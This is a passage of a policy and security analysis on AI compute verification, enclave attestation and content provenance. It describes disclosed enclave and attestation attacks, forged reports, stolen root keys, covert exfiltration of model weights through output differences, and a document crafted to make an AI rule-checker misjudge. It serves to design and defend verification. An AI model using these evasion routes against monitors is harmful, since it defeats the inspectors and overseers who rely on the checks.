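Ammann and Dalrymple, writing for IFP, a US think tank, agree that customers want proof. They compare AI to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers hesitated because only the seller knew how far a car had been driven. But they doubt companies will build the necessary hardware on their own, because no firm has the right mix of skills, money and incentives, and markets tend to undersupply public safety. They therefore want public money to fund its development before industry takes over.

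The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different equipment. Gloria Z relies on confidential virtual machines, which cloud companies already sell without being required to. Ammann and Dalrymple want a second processor and a tamper-proof enclosure around each AI chip. The sale of confidential virtual machines is weak evidence that the market will also supply this hardware.

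### Different adversaries

A private AI service has to withstand a dishonest operator, such as a cloud company technician who wants to read customers' messages. The company itself usually wants to catch that technician, so locked cages and security cameras help. In a treaty, the operator may be the government that is breaking the rules, and it would control the cages, the cameras and the technician. Gloria Z considers it relatively easy for such a government to extract keys from chips by physical means.

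Private services also benefit from the opposing interests of customer and company. The customer's app checks the attestation report and sends no data if the check fails, so a company that cheats loses business. A government that trains a model for its own use may be the developer, operator and customer at once. No one involved would then want to expose cheating, so a foreign inspector would have to do all the checking.

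Designers of commercial systems often leave a state's strongest attacks out of their threat models. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues allow for a cloud provider that controls the network, the hypervisor and the main operating system, but they assume that it cannot make a chip sign a false report and that the system for certifying chips is secure. These assumptions are reasonable for a cloud company renting out standard processors, but much less reasonable for a government that owns the building and can pressure a chip maker within its borders to reveal a key or install a backdoor.

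Third-party evaluation is closer to the commercial case. The developer and the tester have agreed to work together, and they worry about accidental leaks at least as much as sabotage, so a cloud enclave suits them fairly well.

Content provenance hardware faces a threat between those facing cloud servers and treaty hardware. A forger may own the camera, so its maker has to protect the signing key from the person holding the device, just as a treaty's designers would have to protect a chip's key from the state that owns it. In this respect, the Pixel's security chip is a closer model for treaty hardware than a cloud server is. But few forgers have the resources of a national laboratory, and even fewer have any power over Google, which makes the Pixel.

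Commercial demand could cover much of the cost of developing attested AI services that a treaty could use. The treaty would also need chips that resist tampering by their owners and a way to limit undeclared computing, and governments would probably have to pay for those.

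## How one failure can spread across systems that share components

A treaty that relied on commercial chips would benefit from their low price but would also be exposed to their flaws. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail at once because they depend on the same thing. Made-up numbers are the easiest way to see how much sharing components changes the odds of such a failure.

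### An illustration

Suppose an attestation system for data centres, an evaluation service and a scheme for signing photographs each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. (Nobody has measured the real figure.) If the three have nothing in common, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is

0.01^3 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99^3 ≈ 0.03,

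or about 3%.

If all three systems instead rely on one component with the same 1% chance of failing, and nothing else can go wrong, they all fail together. The chance that at least one fails and the chance that all three fail are then both 1%. Years with a failure become about a third as common, but years in which all three fail become 10,000 times as likely. The average number of system failures stays at 0.03 a year.

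Real systems usually share some parts and not others. Reliability engineers describe this with a factor *β*, the fraction of failures that have a common cause. If each system has a yearly failure chance *p*, the chance that all three fail is roughly

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)^3.

With *p* at 1% and a tenth of failures having a common cause, the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than 0.000001. The chance that all three systems fail is therefore about 0.1%, a thousand times the figure for fully independent systems. The chance of at least one failure hardly changes, at 2.8%. Adding a fourth system with the same common cause would barely reduce the chance of all the systems failing, because the first term would stay the same.

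A joint failure does more damage when the affected systems are meant to check each other. If one fault affects both camera signatures and data-centre reports, newspapers and inspectors both have a problem, but neither was relying on the other. An inspector may, however, collect two kinds of evidence about one data centre so that each can catch what the other misses. If both kinds depend on the same chip keys, a failure of those keys could leave the inspector with two false reports that agree with each other.

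### Enclave and attestation flaws of 2025 and 2026

Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws in the enclaves and attestation methods that evaluators use and inspectors hope to use.

According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech used the TEE.fail attack to show that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest enclaves. It also reports both companies' reply that such attacks fall outside their products' threat model.

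The DDRop attack also needs brief physical access. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it broke the integrity of protected memory on Intel and AMD servers and could be used to falsify an Intel enclave's evidence of which software had started.

*Mior* (2026) showed that an operator who controls an AMD server's low-level software can read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports without physical access. AMD has begun to release fixes.

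SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a protocol flaw that can silently divert an attested connection to a compromised machine. According to the article, the flaw affects Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and an IETF working group is responding by adding mathematical checks to its standards.

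Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier statement that physical attacks like TEE.fail are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no repair. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack, and said the software countermeasures that its discoverers recommend would probably be expensive.

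Whether that exclusion is reasonable depends on who runs the server. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that an enclave separates the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it and the party whose data it handles. Under a treaty, the party running the chip may be the government that the inspector suspects, so the manufacturers' exclusion applies to the attacker that the inspector needs to guard against.

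### How far a stolen processor key reaches

TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel and AMD processors, and this also had consequences for NVIDIA's GPUs. A GPU can prove that it is genuine and runs the right firmware, but the evidence that the software sending it work is protected comes from the main processor.

Someone with a stolen processor key could present a false report about the virtual machine alongside a true one about the GPU. A customer would then believe a model was running in an enclave when it had no protection. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers demonstrated this attack on NVIDIA's confidential computing. NVIDIA cannot fix the problem alone, because the stolen keys belong to another company's chips. Tinfoil's combined reports have the same weakness, because the main processor signs them.

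An attacker who steals a key from one machine in one laboratory could also use it to fake reports for any number of machines elsewhere, because many verifiers check only whether a report comes from some genuine, up-to-date processor. An inspector with a register of which chips belong in which building would be harder to fool, because they could spot reports from the wrong chip.

The disclosures affect the three fields very unevenly:

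| Disclosure | Compute governance | Third-party evaluation | Content provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail and DDRop | Serious, because the party under inspection has physical access | Moderate, because the attacker would have to reach the host's servers | No direct effect, because cameras and phones use other chips |
| Mior | Serious for AMD servers without the repairs | Applies to tests on AMD servers | No direct effect |
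| Diverted connections | An inspector might receive data from the wrong machine | Secret questions might go to the wrong machine | No direct effect, because checking a picture needs no live connection to the camera |

The 2026 Gemini tests ran on an Intel processor hosted by Google, the company that the enclave was supposed to keep from seeing the questions. Google could therefore have carried out a physical attack, though it would have had easier ways to cheat. OpenMined's 2024 pilot used an AMD processor. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which TEE.fail, DDRop and Mior did not target.

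Mior deserves the most attention from evaluators because the attacker does not need physical access to the hardware. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes a test in which the attestation report for a malicious virtual machine matched that of a harmless one. The researchers tested Mior on a single AMD processor from the newest of three generations. They consider the two older generations potentially affected but did not test them.

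Besides these results, chipmakers regularly disclose more ordinary flaws. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD published more than 50 notices covering over 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026 alone. They included critical flaws in software for Intel's TDX enclaves, and some had no fix yet. Most such flaws never lead to a forged report, but the 1% in the illustration still looks far too low for an enclave whose owner is trying to break it.

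### Root keys

A chip's attestation key or a camera's signing key sits at the bottom of a chain of certificates. A thief who steals it can impersonate that device, but stealing a key higher in the chain lets them issue certificates for devices that don't exist.

Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, explains the difference with websites. Someone who obtains a site's own key can impersonate that site, while someone who obtains an intermediate key, which a certificate authority uses to sign other certificates, can impersonate any site. Garrett cites a mishandled private key at the certificate authority eMudhra to demonstrate the danger.

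The equivalent in a data centre would be the theft of the keys that NVIDIA, Intel or AMD uses to certify its chips. The thief could forge attestation reports for GPUs that don't exist, showing them running approved software, and every signature would trace correctly to the manufacturer. An export official might then believe that chips in China were in Malaysia, and an evaluator might send secret questions to an unprotected server. Repairing the chips would not help, because they would be working properly.

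TEE.fail took keys only from individual machines, so a manufacturer can in principle revoke those keys without affecting its other chips. A government with power over a manufacturer could order it to certify a false chip, and so might not need to steal any keys.

Content provenance spreads its trust over several certificate authorities. This limits the harm to honest photographers when one authority fails, because pictures certified by the others stay valid. It does less to stop forgers, who need only one authority that verifiers accept. If a trust list held 20 independent authorities, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing control of its keys, the chance that at least one did so would be

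1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18,

or 18% a year. A longer list gives honest users more places to get a certificate, but it also gives a thief more places to look.

### A flaw in one library

Competing companies often use the same code. A well-known example of the risk is ROCA, a flaw researchers disclosed in October 2017 in a library from the German chip maker Infineon. The library generated RSA keys in a way that let an attacker work out the private key from the public key alone.

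Infineon's library was used in smart cards, security tokens and the security chips of many laptops. Its users had little else in common, and many did not know they depended on it. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards, which people used to sign documents and access government services.

The affected chips had official security certifications and could still protect a key from extraction, but that didn't help when anyone could calculate the key from public information. Similarly, if the code that generated the Pixel 10's keys had a flaw like ROCA, an attacker could forge the phone's signatures even if its certified security chip protected every key perfectly.

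A smaller case in 2026 followed a similar pattern. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, publishes reference code for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores a computer's keys and signs reports about its software. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes two flaws in that code. Either flaw could let an attacker with high-level access to a computer falsify an attestation key and then the reports signed with it.

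AMD had built its TPM firmware on the shared code, so the firmware inherited both flaws. AMD had to prepare separate updates for dozens of product lines, with release dates from 8 May to 19 August. TechSpot points out that corrected reference code had been available for months before AMD published its notice. Most of the affected products were laptop, desktop and embedded processors. The only standard server lines affected were the EPYC 4004 and 4005, so the flaws matter less for AI data centres than Mior does.

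The software that checks reports is a shared component too. In August 2026, Intel (2026) announced a flaw in the library that many verifiers use to check reports from its TDX enclaves. The library could return too little detail for a customer to judge a machine's security properly. Intel rated the flaw as medium severity and released a fix. An inspector and an evaluator who both used this library could have received the same incomplete result, even if they had bought different servers.

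ROCA is the clearest precedent for all three fields because key-generation code works the same way whatever the key will sign. A camera, a GPU and an evaluation server might contain the same few hundred lines of key-generation code, even if they come from different makers and fall under different authorities.

### The signature algorithms

A weakness in a signature algorithm would affect more systems than any flaw in a product. It would cause even two systems that share only a signature format, and are otherwise loosely connected, to fail together.

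On 2 December 2026, US security agencies said that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

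The agencies did not say which algorithms the discoveries weakened. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) examines the list of algorithms that the NSA told operators to search for in their systems. The list includes the signature method Ed25519 and, by implication, the widely used elliptic curve P-256, but not the larger curve P-384 or the older RSA method. From this, Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies announced no breakthrough in building quantum ones.

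Garrett considers a more innocent explanation. The NSA may simply want people to use the strongest option their equipment supports, and may tolerate 2,048-bit RSA only because some old equipment supports nothing better. But Chrome and Firefox have also announced moves away from P-256. Chrome will stop trusting P-256 in intermediate certificates, which vouch for other certificates, but will still trust 2,048-bit RSA there. P-256 is the stronger of the two by the usual estimates, so this choice makes little sense unless something has changed.

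There is good evidence that 256-bit curves have a problem, but it comes from interpreting official behaviour and doesn't show what resources an attack would need. An attack that takes a national laboratory months would matter for a treaty long before it drew press coverage.

On 30 November, the same week, Anthropic published separate findings by an internal Claude model on lattice problems. These problems underlie ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, the new US standards meant to replace the old algorithms. The main finding was a faster quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not break either standard, though the panel expects the attack to improve. NIST (2026) also said it remained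 confident in its standards, and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them.

Britain's cybersecurity agency says the unpublished discoveries about today's cryptography are separate from Anthropic's lattice results, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The old algorithms are the urgent worry, and the lattice findings are not a reason to delay replacing them.

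Intel signs TDX reports with P-256, while AMD and NVIDIA sign their attestation reports with P-384, according to the companies' published specifications. If Valsorda is right, a forger might be able to imitate an Intel enclave without physical access to one, but not an AMD enclave or an NVIDIA GPU. C2PA permits several algorithms, including both curves and Ed25519, so only some cameras and editing programs would be exposed.

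Some zero-knowledge proofs are also exposed. The NSA's list includes pairing-based cryptography, a branch of elliptic-curve mathematics, and South and colleagues used a kind of proof that depends on it for test scores. Proof systems that rely only on hash functions, such as Sable and FlashProve, avoid pairing-based cryptography. The hashes in a transparency log avoid it too, although the operator's signature on the log's root may still need replacing.

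#### Old photographs and old chips

Signatures on photographs have to resist forgery for longer than signatures on chips' attestation reports. It does not matter if someone can forge a report's signature ten years after the inspector checked it, but a photograph signed in 2025 may have to convince a reader in 2035. If P-256 signatures became easy to forge in 2028, someone could make a fake photograph in 2029 and give it a valid signature dated 2025.

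A time stamp from an outside authority that uses a stronger algorithm would solve this. Genuine pictures would have stamps from 2025, and a forger could not get one. But the Pixel 10 acts as its own time-stamping authority, so if it used the same weak algorithm for the picture and the time stamp, a forger could fake both.

A chip may support only the algorithms its designers built in, so changing algorithms later can be difficult. Garrett notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. Their owners can switch from P-256 to RSA, but RSA signs much more slowly, a problem for a busy server that needs a signature on every connection. In its 2026 Platform Security Report, Intel calls itself the first processor maker to build "Post-Quantum Ready Cryptography" into its platforms. This is Intel's description of its own products, and the certificates and checking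 software around a processor would also have to change.

The new signatures are also bigger. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. The difference is negligible for a photograph of several megabytes, but it matters more for a security chip with little memory or a log that must return a compact receipt for each of a billion entries.

Garrett also gives a practical reason not to panic about keys in hardware. Extracting a private key from a TPM probably costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. As long as breaking P-256 costs more than that, a sensible attacker would target the chip instead, and a weak key in hardware would still be safer than a strong key on an ordinary disk. Nobody outside the agencies and the companies knows whether breaking P-256 does cost more.

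If all three fields moved to ML-DSA, they would share a new algorithm. ML-DSA has survived more scrutiny than most algorithms, and the AI systems that apparently found problems in the older elliptic curves have also been examining lattices, which ML-DSA is based on. But a future break in ML-DSA would affect cameras, GPUs and evaluation servers at the same time, just as a break in P-256 would.

### Why revocation is slow

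An authority can revoke a key in minutes, but the revocation takes much longer to have any effect. When more systems share the key, everyone has reason to wait longer before enforcing the revocation.

If someone steals a manufacturer's key that certifies 100,000 GPUs, revoking the key invalidates forged reports, but also every report from the genuine chips. Operators can then no longer prove that they are following the rules, and inspectors cannot tell honest data centres from dishonest ones. A government could use this time to run undeclared work. Nikon had a smaller version of this problem when it revoked every certificate it had issued, including those for genuine photographs.

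The chips then need new certificates, but a chip whose old key can no longer be trusted has no obvious way to prove that it is genuine. If the manufacturer had installed a second key that the thief did not get, it could rely on that. Otherwise, somebody might have to inspect or replace the hardware. Ansari's April study allowed four years for new chips to spread through enough data centres, which gives an idea of how long replacement could take.

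Manufacturers have a motive to delay this because they know how disruptive it is. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk records that in 2022 vulnerable Intel platforms still had "trusted" status in attestation months after researchers disclosed their flaws. This let customers who could not yet install a fix keep working, but a verifier who relied on the status had no warning that the evidence was weak.

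Web browsers can withdraw trust faster. Garrett calculated on 4 December that certificate authorities had until the end of the following week to stop issuing from P-256 intermediates, or some of their new certificates would still be unexpired when Chrome stopped trusting them. Chrome can set this deadline because websites renew their certificates often and browsers update themselves. A camera in a war zone or a GPU in a sealed military building may not renew its certificates often or update itself.

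Even a fast migration protects nobody until it is complete. Valsorda points out that signatures become safe only when a verifier no longer accepts any trust anchor (root of trust) that uses the weak algorithm. Suppose 19 of 20 authorities on a trust list move to ML-DSA and one keeps P-256. A forger who can break P-256 can still sign in that authority's name. Photographers who had changed their cameras would get no benefit until every verification program had dropped the old authority, and dropping it would make older photographs signed under it harder to verify.

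### A richer target

The illustration assumed that a shared component fails as often as a separate one. This may be wrong when failures are caused by attackers, because they gain more from breaking a component that many systems share.

Suppose it costs $5 million to find a way of forging one kind of evidence, and defeating each of the three systems is worth $2 million to an attacker. If the systems share no components, the attacker spends $5 million to gain $2 million. If one attack defeats all three, the same $5 million brings in $6 million. Sharing the component makes it worth attacking, even though it is no weaker. These sums are also invented, and a government trying to hide an AI programme would put a much higher value on success.

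The AI systems would also share their hardware with far more lucrative targets. Georgia Tech's summary of *TEE.fail* lists confidential cryptocurrency transactions, end-to-end encrypted chats and the training of proprietary AI models among the things people protect with enclaves. A cryptocurrency thief might pay to develop an attack that a treaty violator could later copy cheaply. An arms-control agency would have little influence over how much effort others put into breaking the chips it relies on.

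A chip built specifically for a treaty would attract fewer thieves, but the most dangerous attackers, the states bound by the treaty, would still have strong reasons to study it.

### One repair for everyone

Supporters of sharing reply that a common flaw also has a common fix. Their strongest evidence is AMD's response to an earlier flaw in its enclaves. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists repairs for four generations or lines of server processor, all of which AMD released to server makers between 26 November and 15 December 2025. For each one, AMD gives the minimum version number that should appear in an attestation report. Any verifier can then reject machines with a lower number, without revoking any keys. An evaluator, a bank and an inspector would all benefit from the same repairs.

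Sharing components can also bring extra scrutiny, as its supporters expect. Security researchers at Intel reported the TPM reference code faults that affected AMD, Intel's main competitor. They had reason to examine the code because the whole industry uses it.

The arithmetic can support this reply. Suppose the extra scrutiny cuts the shared component's yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.2%. If a single failure does damage *L* and a joint failure does damage *J*, the expected yearly damage is

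3 × 0.01 × *L* = 0.03*L* for separate components,

0.002 × *J* for a shared one.

Sharing a component then does less harm on average than using separate ones, unless a joint failure is more than 15 times as bad as a single failure. If scrutiny brought no benefit, that limit would be three times. When the systems serve different people, as a camera scheme and an evaluation service do, a joint failure may be little worse than the separate failures added together. When they are two checks on the same data centre, a joint failure could be much more than 15 times as bad, because the second check is there in case the first fails.

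A repair also has to reach the machines. AMD's first firmware for Mior was dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December. The server makers then have to test and distribute it, and each data centre has to install it. A cloud company will usually install it promptly to keep its customers. A government under inspection may prefer to wait, and a verifier who rejects its old version numbers will get no evidence until the government updates.

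Patching is least reliable against physical attacks, which matter most to a treaty, because vendors may treat them as outside their threat model. AMD made an exception for the flaw described in its notice *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which requires physical access, and issued a fix as an extra layer of defence. It planned no fix for TEE.fail, so verifiers cannot require a patched version.

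## Designs that do not rest on a single component or supplier

Chip makers do not fully defend their products against the people who own them, so a treaty may need a system that keeps working when some of its chips are compromised. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, describes such a system for rival governments. Cankaya published it as a draft so that experts could point out mistakes. The system builds on the taps in Cankaya and colleagues' design and adds a way to examine the recorded work without showing it to the inspector.

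### From network tap to answer

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a data centre runs only approved models.

1. A tap on the network link to each group of servers hashes the traffic in both directions. It sends the inspector signed hashes and nothing else.
2. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator has the original traffic, so it can recompute the hashes and would notice anything extra. Both sides keep the hashes, and the operator also keeps the traffic.
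3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The request travels over a one-way link to a sealed facility inside the data centre.
4. The operator supplies the traffic that matches those hashes, along with the details needed to repeat the computation.
5. At least three small computer clusters in the facility process the same data separately. The operator trusts one, the inspector trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster compares the data with the hashes, reruns the computation and applies the treaty's rules.
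6. If the clusters agree, the facility releases an answer in a form that both sides approved beforehand, such as the hashes of any suspicious records.

Each side still needs some chips that it trusts, but the two sides never have to trust the same chip. Both sides do rely on the same few simple optical parts. A basic splitter, for example, is two glass fibres fused together. Either side can examine it under a microscope, or swap it for a spare and take the original to a laboratory. Cankaya avoids shared chips because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

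Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complicated for either side to vet. Each side therefore pairs them with a much simpler chip that it trusts. The simple chip passes on the inputs but withholds the output that the operator claims to have produced, so a compromised AI chip can't copy that output to fake a match.

Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative in which the verifier reruns declared work in a data centre that all parties trust. One such centre could serve many sites, but confidential data would have to leave the operator's building. Cankaya's preferred arrangement keeps the data on site, so every monitored data centre needs its own sealed facility. Each facility is another place where secrets could leak.

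### What 300 checks can find

Rerunning everything would take about as much computing as the original work, so the inspector checks a sample. If 1% of the records are false, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95,

or about 95%. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%. But a government that keeps cheating at that rate has to pass every audit. After ten separate audits of 300 checks, the chance of catching it is again about 95%.

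Cankaya argues that this is enough because a government that has signed a treaty wants to cheat without anyone finding out. Cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating.

The loss from being caught has to be only slightly larger than the gain when the chance of detection is 95%, but almost four times the gain when the chance is 26%.

The 95% figure assumes that a check always recognises a false record and that the records are complete. If a job's traffic never crosses a tap, there is no record of it to sample. The design therefore also needs guards, sensors to detect hidden radio transmitters, and perhaps memory tests. In one such test, the inspector fills a group of servers with random data and asks for randomly chosen pieces back within a short deadline. Servers that can return all of it have no room left for a hidden model. Filling their working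 memory would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks hours.

A cheat could also hide information in ordinary-looking answers, because inspectors have to tolerate small differences between a computation and its rerun. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

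Cankaya proposes making reruns exact by having the operator record the chip type, model weights, software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* instead proposes measuring how much information could leak. The verifier picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can carry. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no results from one.

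Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed facility, and although they are slow, only a sample of requests would need them. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, and from this Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all the proofs passed, an inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. Those 100 GPUs would be 0.05% of a data centre with 200,000. A model 100 times larger might need ten times as many GPUs for the proofs. But zkLLM proves a whole-number version of the model, and nobody has yet put an exact rerun of ordinary floating-point arithmetic inside such a proof.

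### What exists and what it would cost

Most of the separate parts have some precedent, but nobody has built the whole system.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Taps that copy network traffic | On sale; the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to record its traffic |
| A filter that removes hidden signals from traffic | University prototype on a programmable switch; no version in fixed circuits |
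| A tap whose hashes both sides can check | Software simulation only |
| Exact reruns of AI computations | Demonstrated on a 4-billion-parameter model, with slow software |
| Memory tests | Early experiments |
| A sealed facility with three clusters | On paper |
| Cheap shielding against hidden transmitters | On paper |

Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100,000 megabits. Other researchers' filters have reached the higher speed, so the gap is probably an engineering problem. The sealed facility has precedents in nuclear arms control. One is CIVET, a system that analyses radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes.

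Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The estimate for the taps, from Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, assumes that total traffic is no more than about 100 times the traffic from answering users' requests, but Cankaya lists the real mix of traffic in an AI data centre as an open question. The operator would also have to store the recorded traffic, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as inspectors might ask for it.

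Inspection could be a larger burden than the equipment. Guards and sensors would have to monitor the building, the cables and everyone who enters, and inspectors would take random samples of the optical parts. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months, far less than the four years Ansari allows for new chips to spread. Installation at that speed would be possible only after engineers had built a complete prototype and tested it against attacks.

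The design also suits inference better than training. When a model answers users, a group of a few hundred chips can do the work internally and send out mostly text. A large training run exchanges far more data among far more chips, so inspectors would have to put a boundary around the whole cluster or tap its much faster internal links.

### More chip makers and open designs

A treaty could keep using attestation but require it from several manufacturers, which helps only if the verifier demands evidence from all of them. If the verifier accepts a report from either Intel or AMD, a forger can attack whichever is weaker. The forger has to defeat both if the same job must run in both companies' enclaves and give the same result.

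An Intel processor paired with an NVIDIA GPU does not provide this kind of backup, because each company's report covers a different part of the machine.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, and Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably can't rely only on manufacturers based in one country. Adding a Chinese manufacturer might give each government one report it trusted, but each would have to accept that the report from the other's chip might be false. Cankaya applies the same idea to reruns by using three clusters, and independent witnesses can serve the same purpose for logs.

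Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to reduce reliance on manufacturers' keys. They identify a GPU by its physical characteristics, so a thief who copied the stored key could not use it to impersonate the chip. Their method recognised up to 100% of the chips in small tests. To support a treaty, the method would have to work on many thousands of chips, including some whose owners were trying to fool it.

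Open chip designs address a different weakness: outsiders can't inspect most security chips. Ansari reports a proposal to use OpenTitan or Caliptra for the processor that would sit beside an AI chip and enforce rules. Gloria Z names Tropic Square as another open-design project. Experts from both sides could check the same published designs for mistakes.

Anyone relying on an open chip design would still need to know that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues list checking a scan of a finished chip against its published design as an unsolved research problem. Even a good scan might not be enough. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip without adding circuits or changing its layout, which made the change nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Widespread use of one open design would also create a new common dependency, much like the Infineon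 library that caused the ROCA vulnerability.

### Evidence of tampering

Ansari argues that treaties should aim for tamper-evident hardware, which only has to show afterwards that someone interfered with it, rather than tamper-proof hardware, which would have to stop its owner from interfering at all. The hardware needs to make cheating cost companies and criminal groups more than compliance. If a government with its own chip laboratory tampers with it, the hardware needs to leave signs that an inspector can find.

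The model for such designs is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines accounts of declared nuclear material with visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. These methods do not physically prevent a country from diverting material, but at least one of them is likely to detect it.

Tamper evidence is a good defence against large-scale interference because inspectors need to check only a sample of the chips. If a government had altered 100 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided they could recognise the damage.

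It is a poor defence against the theft of one key, because if the government opened a single chip, the same 300 inspections would have only a 3% chance of including that chip. The government could then use the stolen key to sign false reports for other machines, unless inspectors had tied each key to a particular chip and place. Inspectors who find a broken seal on a uranium store can weigh the uranium, but they cannot measure a chip to find out how many copies of its key exist. A seal also would not reveal a weakness that someone had inserted at the factory before the seal went on.

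Cankaya considers seals useful but expects a treaty to need physical guards for the foreseeable future. Needing guards would reduce one advantage of tamper-evident hardware, which is that inspectors could leave it unattended between visits.

A design can also protect against an algorithm becoming outdated by making the algorithm replaceable. Ansari notes that when cryptography is built into hardware, replacing an algorithm can mean replacing the hardware. Petrie's licensing circuits are an extreme case, because they fix both the public keys and an elliptic-curve signature method in the chip. But circuits that nobody can update are harder to hack, and Cankaya makes the network taps non-programmable for that reason. The taps are separate devices, so the two sides could replace them without replacing the GPUs behind them.

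### Whether the layers are independent

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features on AI chips, network taps, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance alone if fully developed. The three that rely on people could start with little preparation, although their effectiveness is uncertain. The technical layers can probably be evaded until researchers solve many of the problems that Baker and colleagues list.

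Some of these six layers share weaknesses. Network taps and power sensors collect different evidence, but inspectors may analyse both kinds by rerunning declared work on trusted computers, so a flaw in the rerun software could make both analyses wrong. Whistleblowing and interviews both work badly if a government limits a secret project to a few loyal employees. Whistleblowing and power sensors make a better pair, because faking power readings would not stop an engineer from reporting the project.

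Enclaves from different manufacturers may share weaknesses. The TEE.fail and DDRop attacks worked against both Intel and AMD enclaves, which keep protected data in the same kinds of external memory. Running a job in both an Intel and an AMD enclave would protect against a stolen Intel factory key, but not against someone who could attack the memory of both machines.

Cankaya says the three clusters in the sealed facility must come from different supply chains and share little code. But all three have to apply the same treaty rules, and if they used the same program to do so, a mistake in it would produce the same wrong answer on all three. Some rules, such as a ban on using AI for covert propaganda, may require an AI model to judge what a piece of work was for. A document written to make that model misjudge could then cause the same error in every cluster that used it.

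### Provenance signals that contradict each other

Content provenance usually pairs a signed record with a watermark. The two survive different kinds of damage, but one company may supply both. Google puts its SynthID watermark in pictures from its AI tools. It also signs Content Credentials, which Google Photos labels "Info by Google LLC", according to Google. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026 and uses it alongside C2PA metadata. An OpenAI picture therefore combines OpenAI's record with Google's watermark technology. But OpenAI adds both, so a fault in its image generator could leave out both. A way to remove SynthID would also now affect both companies' pictures.

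*Authenticated Contradictions* shows how the two layers can disagree. The researchers generated 500 AI images, added a watermark from Meta and attached signed records that mentioned only human editing. The watermark and the signed records each passed their own checks. The Content Authenticity Initiative's public Verify site displayed a sample image as human-edited and did not check for the watermark. Its only warning was that it did not recognise the researchers' certificate.

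*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* then automatically compared each image's provenance record with its watermark. Even after compression or cropping, the method correctly classified all 3,500 test images, 2,000 of which had contradictory signals. The test used one strong watermark and images whose history the researchers already knew. If a weaker watermark had disappeared, only the misleading record would have remained, and the comparison would have found no contradiction.

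Real cases are harder to settle because the watermark detector may be wrong. In January 2026, journalists asked Google's Gemini chatbot about an image posted by the White House that showed an arrested activist crying. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes three answers:

- In the first test, Gemini reported that SynthID showed signs of Google's AI.
- In the second, it called the image an authentic photograph and did not mention SynthID.
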